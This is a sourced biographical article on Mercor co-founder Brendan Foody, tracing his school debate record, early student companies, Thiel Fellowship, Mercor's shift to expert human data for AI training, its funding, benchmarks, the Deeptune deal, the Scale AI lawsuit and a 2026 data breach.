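# Brendan Foody: from Georgetown and the Thiel Fellowship to chief executive of Mercor

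## Who Foody is, and what records from his student years show

Brendan Foody is the co-founder and chief executive of Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires doctors, lawyers, bankers, poets and other specialists to help AI developers train and test their models. He started it with two school friends, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha. Mercor sells human data, which consists of examples, gradings and tests that people write for developers to use in training or evaluating a model. The specialists work as expert contractors rather than employees, and Mercor pays them by the hour or the task. Much of their work consists of writing rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a person or a program uses to score a model's answer.

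In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Foody why Mercor was advertising for poets at $150 an hour. Foody explained in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that a poet writes down what a good response to a prompt would contain, and which features should add or subtract points. The model then attempts the prompt many times, gets a score for each attempt and learns from the scores. He justified the hourly rate by saying that the model can apply one poet's judgement for billions of users. When taste can't be reduced to a list of criteria, experts can instead repeatedly pick the better of two responses until the model has learned their preferences. Foody said that Mercor had just over 300 staff of its own that month, and that tens of thousands of people were working through its platform.

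He was 22 at the time, and the few records of his earlier life were school debate results, an article in a student newspaper and a handful of university prize announcements.

### Debate at Bellarmine

The records begin at Bellarmine College Preparatory, a Jesuit high school in San Jose that all three founders attended. In October 2020, at the opening league tournaments of his last school year, Foody came second in national extemporaneous speaking and third in impromptu speaking, one place ahead of Midha both times, according to Bellarmine's *Speech and Debate Team Opens Back-To-Back League Tournaments*. Extemporaneous speakers get a question on current affairs and a short time to prepare a speech on it. Policy debate calls on other skills, because teams of two argue over a single resolution all year (criminal justice reform that year) and have to get through a lot of printed evidence quickly.

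In policy debate, Hiremath and Midha won the National Speech & Debate Association's 2021 national tournament, while Foody and his partner, Avi Upadhyayula, finished tenth, according to Bellarmine College Preparatory's *Bells Speech & Debate Tops in the Country* (2021). It also reports that Hiremath and Midha had won the Tournament of Champions and the National Debate Coaches Association title. The National Speech & Debate Association's *2021 National Speech & Debate Champions* and the National Debate Coaches Association's list of past winners confirm the pair's titles from those two organisations and name nobody else from the school.

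Foody gives the same account. He told Cowen that he had won awards for speaking but "wasn't nearly as good as my co-founders", and he credited all three national titles to them. Coverage that groups the founders together can easily obscure this difference. In 2025, KTVU's *3 Bay Area high school friends and college drop-outs* quoted Bellarmine's principal, who called all three some of the top debaters in the school's history and captains of its team. A viewer could reasonably think that Foody shared the championships. Gujarat Samachar's *Two Indian-American schoolmates among trio who are world's youngest self-made billionaires* credits only Hiremath and Midha with the titles.

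Foody attributes the gap between himself and his friends to dyslexia, an explanation that rests on his word alone. He told Cowen that he would stumble over words or mix things up, and that reading through evidence at the pace of a debate round was something he "could never do". He said the experience was humbling and taught him to work out where he is unusually strong and spend less effort on his weaknesses, advice he now gives Mercor's employees. Cowen raised the published finding that dyslexia and entrepreneurship go together and asked why. Foody was not sure. He guessed that approaching problems differently allows for more creativity, and agreed that Cowen's own hypothesis, that dyslexic children learn early to delegate, might be right.

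### The first Mercor

After high school, Foody and Midha went to Georgetown University, Foody to its McDonough School of Business and Midha to its School of Foreign Service. Hiremath went to Harvard. In April 2022, towards the end of their first year, the three won the top undergraduate prize at the Georgetown Entrepreneurship Challenge, the university's largest pitch competition. The Hoya (2022), Georgetown's student newspaper, reported that the judges chose them from 60 teams and that the prize was $10,000. It also reported that they had founded Mercor in January 2022, though Cowen and KTVU date the company from 2023.

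At the time of that article, Mercor was a software agency. Its founders looked for engineers at the Indian Institutes of Technology, a group of highly selective public universities. Start-ups came to Mercor for an app, a website or a small change to their existing code, and Mercor assigned some of these engineers to the job at what Hiremath called an affordable price. A client that liked the engineers could then hire them directly. Foody argued that a young company wants the predictability of a contractor but also needs its own team as it changes its product and raises money. He told the paper that no other software contractor offered both. That claim is somewhat doubtful, because trying out contractors before hiring them was already common in staffing.

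How far the business had got is harder to tell. Hiremath said that the founders were still building the platform on which entrepreneurs would find a suitable team. The Hoya named three clients, at least two of them close to campus:

- Pentada, a platform for finance and commerce apps;
- Attend, an app with which students log their presence in class by scanning a code, for which Mercor built the code and the dashboard;
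- Hoyadle, a Georgetown version of the word game Wordle.

The Hoyadle job is the only one that a client described. Chris Delaney, a classmate in the business school, had written code for the game. Foody secured the web address, had the site running within a few hours and advertised it on Instagram. The job was as much a favour between first-year students as a contract, and no Indian engineer appears in the account.

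Mercor planned to sponsor a hackathon, a timed programming contest, at IIT Kharagpur on 27 April. Hiremath said 500 participants would compete for the chance to work on software for Mercor's clients. Foody hoped venture capital firms would refer their early investments to Mercor, so that its clients would have enough funding. Hiremath was most concerned with how to run many projects at once without losing control of them.

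The plan the founders described to The Hoya did not involve AI. Only its recruiting and the name survive in the present company. Foody told KTVU in 2025 that Mercor grew out of working with very talented people, particularly in India, who were not getting job opportunities, and that language models later offered a way to automate résumé reading and interviews. Midha had studied Latin at Bellarmine, and Foody translates "Mercor" as "marketplace", though strictly it is a verb meaning "I trade".

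The McDonough School of Business's announcement, *Entrepreneurs Win $35,000, Awards at the 2022 Georgetown Entrepreneurship Challenge Finals* (2022), dates the finals to 8 April and lists the winner as "Mercor by Brendan Foody", without mentioning Hiremath or Midha. The Hoya gives the date as 7 April and names all three as founders. The difference in dates hardly matters, but The Hoya is the more reliable source on the founders because its reporter interviewed both Foody and Hiremath.

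### Seros and the prize of February 2023

Foody founded another company, Seros, at Georgetown before Mercor. *Brendan Foody (B'25) Wins BIG EAST Startup Challenge for His Company Seros* (McDonough School of Business, 2023) dates its founding to November 2021, two months before The Hoya's date for Mercor. Seros was meant to move the personal computer into the cloud, with the processor and storage in a data centre. The user's own device would only show the picture and send back typing and touches. This requires a fast connection, so the pitch emphasised 5G, fibre and the Starlink satellite network. Foody traced the idea to a 2015 trip to Myanmar, where he saw many people with smartphones but no access to a computer. He wanted to give them a powerful one through the connection they already had.

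The business school also reported that Foody had cut the cost of access to a powerful computer by 90%, but it gave no baseline. Renting such a machine remotely for a few hours a month is far cheaper than buying one, whoever runs the service, so the saving could come from a technical advance or simply from comparing rent with a purchase price.

Seros won the top prize of $5,000 in Georgetown's Ventures and Values competition, which grew out of the university's ethics courses. Georgetown Entrepreneurship's *Winners of Ventures and Values Pitch Competition!* describes another year's edition, in which students first defended their business ideas in class against hypothetical ethical dilemmas, then tried to persuade a panel that the ideas were both profitable and ethical. Seros also won the 2023 BIG EAST Startup Challenge, which brought together student founders from the 11 universities of the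 BIG EAST athletic conference.

The month of that second win matters for the history of Mercor, and notices from Georgetown and two other universities help establish it. Seton Hall University's *BIG EAST Startup Challenge* (2023), the host's invitation, set the event for the evening of Thursday 16 February. Xavier University's *Xavier finance major Reisig places third at BIG EAST Startup Challenge* (2023), published on 17 February, reported that the contest was held the night before. Georgetown Entrepreneurship, the university's office for student founders, congratulated Foody on winning "last night".

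Foody is much more likely to have won than the team named in one conflicting account. Keeperman (2023), in *Seton Hall Hosts Fourth Annual Big East Startup Challenge*, an article for the host university's student paper, reported that a Providence College team called SustainaTec won a $10,000 grand prize. The article appeared on 6 March, almost three weeks after the event, and may also have the wrong keynote speaker. It names Michael Strahan, the former American football player, whereas the host's announcement a week before the contest, Seton Hall University's *Seton Hall Hosts Fourth Annual Big East Startup Challenge* (2023), named the businesswoman Betty Manetta, although the speaker may have changed late. Georgetown's note on the result dates from the morning after the contest, and its business school published a full profile of Foody as the winner, with an interview. Both come from Foody's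 own university, which had an interest in the news but was unlikely to be wrong about it.

In mid-February 2023, in his second year, Foody was competing as the founder of Seros. The business school's article on the win mentioned Mercor once, as "one of his other business ideas", and described it as a data-driven recruiting platform for software engineers in India. That phrase is hard to reconcile with any account in which Mercor had been his only occupation since January 2022, but it does not show how he divided his time, since an article about a prize for Seros would naturally put Seros first. Foody told the school that he had been thinking about Seros for three years and working on it for more than one, which covers nearly the whole period since The Hoya's founding date for Mercor.

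The prizes are poor evidence of whether either company made money. At the Georgetown challenge, each team had five minutes to pitch and three to answer questions, and the judges scored feasibility, the team's abilities, the company's fit with Jesuit values and the persuasiveness of the pitch. The BIG EAST judges ranked the idea, the market need, the value proposition, the feasibility and the presentation. Sales were not a criterion in either contest, and the BIG EAST contest may have excluded businesses with high sales. Villanova University's *BIG EAST Startup Challenge* gives the rules for a later edition, which was open only to companies with less than $50,000 in revenue and less than $50,000 in investment. If the same limits applied in 2023, the win indicates that Seros was below them, but not that it had any revenue.

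The Hoya named Mercor's clients but no fees, and the business school gave no user or revenue figures for Seros. The only sums on record are the prizes, $10,000 for Mercor and $5,000 for Seros, plus whatever the BIG EAST winner received (third place paid $500, according to Xavier). Small sums mattered to Mercor's founders, who, Foody told Cowen, had a hard time getting $10,000 of working capital in the early days. Seros soon became a brief mention in his biography. A speaker biography on Imagination in Action's site, written when Mercor's recurring revenue was still in seven figures, introduces him as Mercor's chief executive and adds that he also founded "a cloud computing company".

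### The doughnut stand

In eighth grade, at about 13, Foody ran a doughnut stand, the only one of his early businesses for which there are prices. The figures all come from Foody, who told the story to Cowen as a comic one some eight years later. He cycled to a nearby Safeway supermarket, bought doughnuts at $5 a dozen, or about 42 cents each, and sold them at his middle school for $2 apiece. When the principal called him in and shut the stand down, he moved it about 50 feet beyond the school's boundary.

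He then scaled up, paying his mother $20 a week to drive him in her minivan. He based the price on what an Uber would cost, since he needed a car that would wait while he loaded 10 or 20 dozen doughnuts. Ten dozen would have cost him $50 and brought in $240 if he sold them all. He used doughnuts to pay the friends who helped him, because they valued each one at $2 and it cost him 42 cents.

Rivals began selling better doughnuts, which they bought from a shop called Chuck's Donuts for $1 each. Foody cut his price to $1 for two weeks. At that price he still made a profit of 58 cents on each doughnut while they made nothing, and by his account this drove them out of business. He told Cowen that he had not yet learned about laws against anti-competitive conduct.

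## Leaving Georgetown, founding Mercor and the Thiel Fellowship: the accounts compared

### The São Paulo story

The usual account of Mercor's origin begins at a hackathon in São Paulo. Roytburg (2025), in the Fortune profile *Meet the world’s youngest self-made billionaire*, wrote that Foody and his co-founders had the idea there to match companies with skilled engineers abroad, handle the logistics and keep a share of the fee. Their first client agreed to pay $500 a week for a developer, and Mercor passed on roughly 70% of that. Within nine months the company had $1 million in annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

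On those terms the engineer got $350 a week and Mercor $150. Over a full year the client would have paid $26,000, of which Mercor would have kept $7,800. Roytburg doesn't specify whether the million is gross revenue, meaning everything clients paid, or only Mercor's share. About 38 developers at that rate would produce a million in gross revenue, but it would take about 128 for Mercor's share to reach that amount. Gross revenue is the likelier reading, since start-ups seldom quote the smaller of two figures.

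Nobody has published a date for the hackathon. Roytburg puts it "a few months" before the spring finals of 2023, which suggests a date between December 2022 and February 2023. Quinn's profile for Mercor's investor Felicis, *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, says it lasted three weeks. Foody could hardly have spent three weeks of term in Brazil, so the winter break is the best guess. That would also fit a founding date of January 2023. The accounts differ on who was there. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, mentions only Foody.

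The agency the founders described to The Hoya in April 2022 already relied on Indian engineers, so the idea of hiring engineers abroad predates the São Paulo trip. The trip may have changed what they sold. In 2022 a client paid for a piece of software and got a team to build it, whereas the $500 client paid for one developer by the week. Contrary Research says the founders at first did this by hand, pairing Indian developers with American start-ups over WhatsApp and Google Sheets from their dorm rooms. According to Quinn, the first customers were friends at Harvard.

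### January 2022 or January 2023

Foody gave the later date in *Introducing Mercor*, the company's funding announcement of 10 January 2024 (Foody, 2024). He wrote that the three had founded Mercor in January 2023 and built it from their dorm rooms to seven figures of annual recurring revenue before raising any capital. Hiremath gave Harvard's student newspaper the same founding date that March, and Contrary Research repeats it. *Mercor*, a page by the investor Emergence Capital, lists the year as 2023.

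A press release that Mercor issued in April 2022, *Software Development and Recruitment Startup Mercor.io Sees Early Success*, gives January 2022 as the founding date, as The Hoya did. It also reports that the company was on track for a record $40,000 in revenue that month; the newspaper and the university gave no sales figure. At the later price of $500 a week, that would be the work of about 18 developers. American product managers dealt with the clients and passed tasks on to the engineers.

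The figure is a forecast in a company's own advertisement, and one large invoice in a single month could have produced it. If it is roughly right, though, Mercor had annualised revenue of $480,000 nine months before its official founding. The $500 client would then have been the first customer of a new line of business rather than of the company.

Other evidence of the company in 2022 doesn't depend on its own publicity. *CodeNite May 2022 x Mercor, organised by CodeClub, IIT Kharagpur* (shivansh1102, 2022), a notice posted by a student organiser on 2 May, announced a contest for the evening of 7 May. This was either the event Mercor had planned for 27 April, ten days late, or a second one. It was more modest than the word "hackathon" suggests, a two-and-a-half-hour programming contest with prizes of 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 rupees, less than $100 in all. The top participants might get job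 offers from Mercor, which the notice described as a software development agency. Mercor was advertising for software engineers, a cloud architect and interns.

Three weeks later, on 22 May 2022, Mercor.io Corporation applied to register the name for "employment recruiting services", according to TrademarkDir's *MERCOR Trademark*, a directory copy of the US trademark record. The filing history shows no transfer to another owner, and the mark was registered in April 2026. GleanMark's *Mercor.io Corporation*, another copy of the data, lists two further applications by the same corporation in March 2026, for recruitment software and for tests of AI models. Going by these records, the corporation that applied as a student agency is the one that now trades as Mercor.

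One way to reconcile the dates is that the founders started informally in 2022 and incorporated in January 2023. The trademark record counts against this, because a corporation was already applying for the name in May 2022, though only the certificate of incorporation would give the exact date. The applicant also claimed to have first used the name in February 2021, when the founders were still at school. Quinn reports that during the pandemic Foody ran a business building software for start-ups that used Amazon's cloud servers, and that Hiremath joined him. The founders may have counted that business as the first use, but it wasn't a recruiting service, and no other source dates the name that early.

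Alternatively, they may well regard the 2022 company as a student project that doesn't count, though none of them has said so publicly. It was more than coursework, since it had paying clients, a trademark application and job advertisements.

The best-supported reading is that the founders restarted Mercor under the same name. Hiremath came close to describing a restart to Thamini Vijeyasingam of the Harvard Crimson. *Harvard College Dropout's AI-Recruitment Startup Mercor Receives $2 Billion Valuation* reports that the founders had been running a software development shop that recruited a team for each job, and realised "very, very quickly" that the valuable part was the people they were finding. That matches the 2022 agency and the single developer in the São Paulo story. It also fits the business school's mention of Mercor in February 2023, since a mention only in passing would be odd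 if the agency were still taking $40,000 a month. Either sales had fallen by then or the forecast had been too hopeful.

No founder says in these accounts that the company began again in January 2023. The agency was already offering recruitment in 2022 and had applied to trademark its name for that service, so January 2023 was not a complete break.

The choice of start date affects how fast the company appears to have grown. Nine months from January 2023 ends around October of that year, which fits KTVU's dating of the first funding round to 2023. If the count starts in January 2022, the same million took about 21 months. That is still quick for a company without investors, but the founders had a year of practice, some clients and a source of engineers before the usual account begins. Forge's *Mercor IPO*, a page on a platform for trading private shares, lists 2022 as the founding year but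 gives no basis for it.

### Leaving university

Foody told Roytburg that he knew he wanted to drop out before the finals of his sophomore year, in spring 2023. "I just didn't go to finals," he said. He explained that college had required discipline, but he couldn't stop thinking about Mercor.

A student who misses exams remains enrolled until he or the university acts. Quinn is careful on this point, writing that Foody "effectively dropped out" and that Hiremath, after deliberating longer, took a leave of absence. Only Vijeyasingam reports a formal withdrawal, writing that Foody and Midha "officially withdrew" from Georgetown at the same time as Hiremath left Harvard.

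Hiremath's account is the closest to the events. In March 2024, in the week the Thiel Fellowship chose him, he told the Crimson that he had already dropped out after finishing his sophomore year. Comparing Mercor with a student club, he said he had put 60 or 70 hours a week into it during his last spring at Harvard. But he also said that he was on "an indefinite leave of absence", which normally allows a student to return. *Five Harvard Students Just Won $100,000 From Peter Thiel* (Gong and Kukulowicz) ran under a headline saying that the winners now had to drop out, although the article reports that Hiremath had done so the year before.

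Contrary Research gives the opposite order, saying that all three won the fellowship in March 2024 and "subsequently dropped out of college permanently". This could be true of Hiremath if he gave up his place at Harvard after the award, but it conflicts with Vijeyasingam's report that Foody officially withdrew in 2023. Georgetown's registrar could settle the formal date, but nobody reports Foody attending classes after the spring of 2023.

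The order matters because people often credit the fellowship with the decision to leave college. Arshad (2025), in *These Gen Z and millennial founders dropped out of college*, another Fortune article, writes that Hiremath found diminishing returns at Harvard and chose the fellowship instead so that he could give the company everything. By the time of the award, he had been gone for about ten months, and Mercor had seven-figure revenue and had announced $3.6 million from investors, twelve times the $300,000 the three founders would share. Vijeyasingam notes that Hiremath left Harvard before the company had raised anything, and he told her that he had no specific logical reason, only "an emotional pull". Midha's stated motive, which Arshad quotes from The New York Times, was dread of missing the AI boom. None of this depended on the fellowship, which at most made the founders less likely to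 go back.

### What the fellowship is

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early critic of the value of degrees, set up the fellowship in 2011 for people who would rather build something than study. It lasts two years and was open to people under 22 when Foody won it. The Thiel Foundation gave each 2024 fellow $100,000 to spend as they liked and introductions to founders, investors, scientists and former fellows. The grant had risen to $200,000 by August 2025, according to Arshad.

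In return, the foundation asks fellows to work full-time on their project, free of "traditional academic constraints". Gong and Kukulowicz say more bluntly that fellows must drop out. The difference is small in practice but explains how Hiremath could be both a fellow and a Harvard student on leave.

The 2024 Thiel Fellowship class had 20 members and joined 270 earlier fellows. Six of the 20 came from two companies, Mercor and the chip designer Etched. Each of Mercor's founders had his own entry in the announcement. Foody's described a single global labour market that could handle "interviews and evaluations of everyone on Earth", and called labour aggregation "the most impactful opportunity in history". Hiremath's was about the AI interviewer, and Midha's was about talented people whom employers overlook because their résumés lack prestige. All three entries presented Mercor as a hiring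 company and did not mention training AI models, the work that later made up most of its business.

### The case against college, and against the fellowship

Thiel said in the same announcement that "Today's universities are as corrupt as the medieval Catholic Church." The fellowship's director, Alex Handy, praised the class for rejecting red tape and self-censorship. Both statements are slogans, but Arshad reports a more substantive argument about debt that Thiel made when the programme began. He argued that graduates with debt have to take well-paid jobs, whether or not the work does the country much good, so college steers able people away from risky and useful projects.

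Arshad backs this up with an average cost of $38,270 a year and a survey by the jobs site Indeed, in which about 38% of graduates felt that their loans had held back their careers more than the diploma had helped, though most did not say so. The argument is also about how Americans pay for college, and cheaper tuition would address that problem as well as dropping out would. It is of little use to the great majority of students because they have no company to leave college for.

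Arshad argues that the alternative works by citing more than 11 companies founded by fellows and worth over $1 billion each, with a combined value above $100 billion. She calls the fellowship "responsible for" the value its alumni have created. She concedes that not every fellow has succeeded, but this doesn't go far enough, because the fellowship picks people who already look likely to succeed. Mercor's founders, for example, had left college, found customers and raised money before the foundation chose them, so most of what they achieved afterwards might have happened anyway. A fair test would compare fellows with finalists who narrowly missed out, and neither Arshad nor the foundation's announcement makes that comparison.

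Some fellows have a better claim to have needed the programme. Dylan Field left Brown University to take the grant, and by Arshad's account his design company, Figma, only got going after that. He valued the uninterrupted time more than anything a degree could have given him. Lucy Guo, a co-founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, credits the ambitious people she met through the fellowship. Both are among the programme's most successful alumni, which is a reason for caution, but their accounts do describe how the grant could change what someone does.

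### Scaling it up

Foody thinks the Thiel Fellowship should be far larger. When Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler how it could improve its methods, Foody said that, like any employer, it can interview only a fraction of a percent of the people who might suit it. Mercor had worked with the programme on using AI interviews to assess candidates and using models to search the transcripts for signs of who would make a good fellow.

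Cowen doubted that more applicants would help the programme. Thiel is a controversial figure, and applying to him takes "a certain orneriness", so applicants are to some extent self-selected. Cowen suggested that the programme works well because it draws on this small pool. He also wondered whether Thiel's skill at judging people attracted to him would extend to choosing a lifeguard.

Foody agreed about the lifeguard and accepted that referrals would always matter, because "great people know great people". But he replied that the fellowship also exists for people from unconventional backgrounds, anywhere in the world, who would never get a meeting with an investor, and referrals will tend to miss them. Foody proposed a panel of experts from every industry to cover fields that Thiel doesn't know.

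Foody said the programme could "absolutely" grow tenfold, and thought a hundredfold was possible too. When Cowen, laughing, raised the figure to 100,000-fold, Foody imagined Thiel interviewing everyone in the world at 18 or 20 and deciding whether to give each of them $100,000. He expected something like this to happen once the technology was ready. At the 2024 rate, the grants for one class came to $2 million. A hundredfold increase would mean $200 million for 2,000 fellows, which a rich foundation could afford. A 100,000-fold increase would mean $200 billion for two million fellows, and the fellowship would no longer be a prize for exceptional people.

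Foody has a commercial interest in the method because Mercor was built on automated interviewing, and he gave Cowen no results from the work with the fellowship. Good results would be hard to get, because a model can only learn which answers predict success from fellows whose companies have had time to succeed or fail. There were fewer than 300 fellows before the 2024 class, with very few outstanding cases among them. Foody expected that in ten years AI would predict job performance from interviews better than people do, partly because people are bad at it, but that illness or family trouble would still make some predictions wrong. He also thought that a full panel of human experts would outperform the best models "for a long time".

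## Foody as chief executive: company statements, lawsuits and workers' accounts

### From hiring engineers to human data

By mid-2023 Foody and his co-founders had too many engineers and start-ups to match by hand, so they built a program to interview candidates. Each candidate talks on video for 20 minutes with a voice agent that draws its questions from the résumé and follows up on the answers. Contrary Research reports that candidates can retake the interview up to three times and that Mercor reuses a pass for other roles, so they don't have to prove the same skill again.

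In August 2023 a customer introduced Mercor's founders over Zoom to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Two days later they met all of xAI's co-founders except Musk at Tesla's Bay Area offices. Nothing suggests that they made a sale. xAI was still pre-training its model, the early stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of existing data, and did not yet need human data. But Foody told Quinn that the founders took the invitation as evidence of a market, because people of that standing wouldn't normally make time for them.

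Mercor's first large job in human data came through Scale AI, then the best-known data-labelling company and later a rival. Scale agreed to take more than 1,000 of Mercor's engineers for its work with AI laboratories. Foody thought this would be more efficient than approaching the laboratories himself. The engineers soon complained of missed pay and a badly managed platform. Mercor then approached customers directly, and within a couple of months it was working for the coding company Cognition and a leading laboratory. Quinn wrote this account for Felicis, a Mercor investor, and gives only Mercor's side of the split with Scale.

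Mercor took longer to move from hiring into AI training than the xAI story suggests. The founders still described it as a hiring company in their Thiel Fellowship entries of March 2024, and Contrary Research dates the move to 2024 and 2025.

Mercor's pool of interviewed candidates suited what the laboratories had begun to need. Most human data had come from low-skilled labelling, which takes a lot of people but little screening. As models improved, developers needed, at short notice, hundreds of people who could spot a flawed diagnosis or a weak legal argument. Recruiting firms could take months to find them, and the labelling companies had few experts among their many workers. Mercor had already interviewed its candidates and kept the results, and it could handle their contracts and pay. Its first pool consisted mainly of software engineers, so it still had to find the doctors and lawyers,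 but it could screen them in the same way.

Foody also argues that the best 10 to 20% of contributors produce most of the improvement in a model, so choosing the right people matters more than hiring many. Contrary Research adds that every finished project gives Mercor evidence of who works well. That should help Mercor choose better contributors for later projects, though nobody has published figures showing how much.

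Mercor was also lucky. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion, and OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta, stopped using Scale. Hiremath said it is rare for "your biggest competitor" to get "torpedoed overnight".

### Funding, revenue and what Mercor keeps

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2023, announced January 2024 | $3.6 million | Not stated; General Catalyst took part | Not stated |
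| Series A | September 2024 | $30 million or $32 million | Benchmark | $250 million |
| Series B | February 2025 | $100 million | Felicis | $2 billion |
| Series C | October 2025 | $350 million | Felicis | $10 billion |
| Series D | November 2026 | $750 million | None named | $20 billion |

The early funding rounds are the least certain. YesPress, an unsigned company profile, names the seed investors and lists a $30 million Series A led by Benchmark. Caproasia's *United States AI-Recruiting Platform Mercor Raised New Funding at $2 Billion Valuation* gives $32 million and lists Benchmark only as one of the investors. The published totals don't resolve the difference, because Contrary Research's total of $483.6 million through Series C fits the lower figure exactly, while that of Sacra, which researches private companies, is $486 million and fits the higher one.

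Some of the Series D money went to Mercor's employees. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced that the round included an employee tender, in which staff sell some of their shares to investors. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, notes that the company hasn't disclosed how much of the $750 million was new capital. In July, before the round was announced, Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Mercor was telling investors it already had an offer at a $20 billion valuation.

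Mercor's annualised revenue was $75 million in February 2025 and $450 million around the Series C that October, according to Contrary Research. Quinn reports that it had already passed $500 million in September, so one of the two autumn figures is slightly off. The company put it at $1 billion in March 2026, and Foody announced in July that it had passed $2 billion in June. Sacra estimates $3 billion for the end of October.

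When a company is growing this fast, the revenue it books over a year is much lower than its annualised revenue at the end of that year. Sacra puts Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 70% more than in all of 2025. That implies customers paid roughly $360 million for work done in 2025, although annualised revenue was $760 million at the end of the year.

Foody called Mercor's rise from $1 million to $2 billion in 24 months "the fastest growth trajectory ever". The 24-month figure is doubtful, because Sacra puts Mercor at $1 million by the end of 2023, which would make the rise 30 months long. The founders say they reached $1 million within nine months of January 2023, which would make it longer still.

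Most of the revenue goes to the contractors. Contrary Research puts Mercor's share at about 35%, but describes it both as a mark-up on contractors' pay and as a "take rate", meaning a share of what the customer pays. For an expert who earns $85 an hour, Mercor's reported average, the two readings give different bills:

- With a 35% mark-up, the customer pays $114.75 and Mercor keeps $29.75, or 26% of the bill.
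- With a 35% margin, the customer pays $130.77 and Mercor keeps $45.77.

On $2 billion of annualised revenue, Mercor would keep about $520 million in the first case and $700 million in the second. Sacra says contractors receive 60 to 70% of gross revenue, which fits the margin better. Mercor pays for staff, computing and other costs out of its share. It made a profit of $6 million in the first half of 2025.

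Another company figure is hard to reconcile with these. In October 2025 Mercor was reportedly paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day. That is about $548 million a year, more than the $450 million it was supposedly taking in. If it paid them only on working days, the total would be $390 million, which would still leave Mercor just 13% of its revenue. The likeliest explanation is that the two figures date from different weeks of a quarter in which revenue was rising steeply.

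The valuation has grown more slowly than the revenue. Investors valued the company at about 22 times its annualised revenue in October 2025, and at about 7 times a year later if Sacra's estimate is right. They may expect slower growth from a larger company, or have become warier of revenue that mostly passes through to contractors and comes from a handful of laboratories.

### Foody's title and decisions

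Foody is Mercor's chief executive. Hiremath, previously chief technology officer, became co-chief executive in the first half of 2026, so Quinn, Riley and Contrary Research call both men co-chief executives. Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* notes that Foody's own title doesn't include "co-", and he signed the Series D announcement as "Co-founder / CEO". According to Quinn, Foody concentrates on customers, while Hiremath runs engineering, product and the newer business with ordinary companies. A former employee told Gazetteer SF that Foody wanted Hiremath out. In November, Hiremath was still speaking for the company as co-chief executive.

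In May 2025 Mercor hired Sundeep Jain, a former chief product officer of Uber, as its first president. It is unclear how far this was Foody's choice. One former employee believed Benchmark had "installed" Jain because Mercor "needed an adult". Benchmark did not respond to Gazetteer SF's questions. That October Midha stepped down as chief operating officer and became chairman of the board. Former staff said Jain's control of operations had pushed Midha aside, but Foody publicly called the move Midha's own "bittersweet decision".

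That same month, Mercor launched APEX, the AI Productivity Index, a benchmark of professional work. About 100 experts helped write its 200 tasks in investment banking, consulting, law and medicine, each of which would take a professional one to eight hours. Each task had a grading rubric, with 29 criteria on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked first of 21 models with a score of 64.2%, but no model met Mercor's standard for unsupervised work. In January 2026 the company added APEX-Agents, which tests models in a simulated office with files and tools. Every model finished less than a quarter of those tasks on the first attempt, and the best finished about 40% when allowed up to eight attempts.

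Those scores are for models that newer ones have since replaced. Mercor also has a commercial interest in the scores, because it sells training data from lawyers, and a low score in corporate law is a reason to buy more of it. This is a good reason for outsiders to check the tasks and the pass mark, though it doesn't make the tests unfair.

Foody's part in the purchase of Deeptune is much better documented. Deeptune builds working copies of business software, such as Excel, Slack and Salesforce, where AI agents can practise without damaging anything real. Mercor was already a Deeptune customer, and its experts wrote the tasks and rubrics for such training. Lazarus (2026) reported the deal on 9 July 2026 in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, and found that Foody had personally invested in Deeptune's $43 million funding round about three months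 earlier. He told her that a possible acquisition was "in a lot of ways the main motivation" for investing.

As a Deeptune shareholder, Foody stood to gain from a high sale price, even though his job as Mercor's chief executive was to seek a low one. Dina raised the conflict of interest the next day. Foody's stake in Mercor was worth billions on paper, so he probably had more to lose than to gain if Mercor overpaid. But the companies didn't disclose the price, and neither the size of his investment in Deeptune nor his role in Mercor's approval of the deal is public.

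Deeptune is part of a plan to sell to companies outside the AI industry. In the Series D announcement, Foody argued that a business can start from an open model, test it on its own workflows and train it further for a fraction of what the leading laboratories spend. He also wrote that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, and that if this ratio spread through the economy, it would point to close to double-digit GDP growth over the next five years. The inference is weak because a company's spending on AI doesn't show how much more it produces, and Mercor's salary bill leaves out contractors, who are by far its largest labour cost.

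### The Scale AI lawsuit

Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale manager, Eugene Ling, in federal court in San Francisco on 3 September 2025. The company alleged that Ling had copied more than 100 confidential documents to a personal Google Drive, many of them about one large customer, and had pitched Mercor's services to that customer while still working for Scale. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports Scale's claim that Mercor's lawyer had "conceded" that the files were still on the drive and that Ling was working on the same customer's account.

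Scale's complaint also alleged that Foody met Ling while Ling still worked for Scale (Claims Journal, 2025). Gizmodo's *AI Startups and the Case of the Allegedly Missing Trade Secrets* places the downloads after that meeting. Meeting a rival's employee is ordinary recruiting, but the timing would matter if Foody had asked for the documents or known about them. Neither outlet reports such an allegation.

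Midha, responding for the company, said that Mercor had no interest in Scale's secrets and had never opened the files, and that six days before the suit it had offered to have Ling destroy them. Scale replied that this would have destroyed key evidence. Ling wrote on social media that he had never used the files and had meant no harm.

Scale later dropped the case. Sacra reports that the dismissal was voluntary and "with prejudice", so Scale can't bring the same claims again. Such dismissals often follow a settlement, but Sacra doesn't give any terms. If Sacra is right, the court never decided whether Mercor used anything that belonged to Scale.

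### The data breach

In March 2026 hackers got into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, an open-source library that many AI tools rely on. Lazarus reports that the hackers took contractors' Social Security numbers, passport scans, interview recordings and facial biometrics, along with records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta trains its models. The usual estimate of the amount stolen, four terabytes, comes from the hackers' claims. A group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and offered the data for sale.

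Mercor acknowledges the breach, but how far the company was to blame and what it owes the people whose data it held are still in dispute. By mid-2026 it faced at least seven class actions, according to Gazetteer SF. A former employee blamed a "culture of speed over security" as much as the compromised software, though this is one person's opinion and not a technical finding. Nobody quoted in these accounts accuses Foody of a specific decision that let the hackers in.

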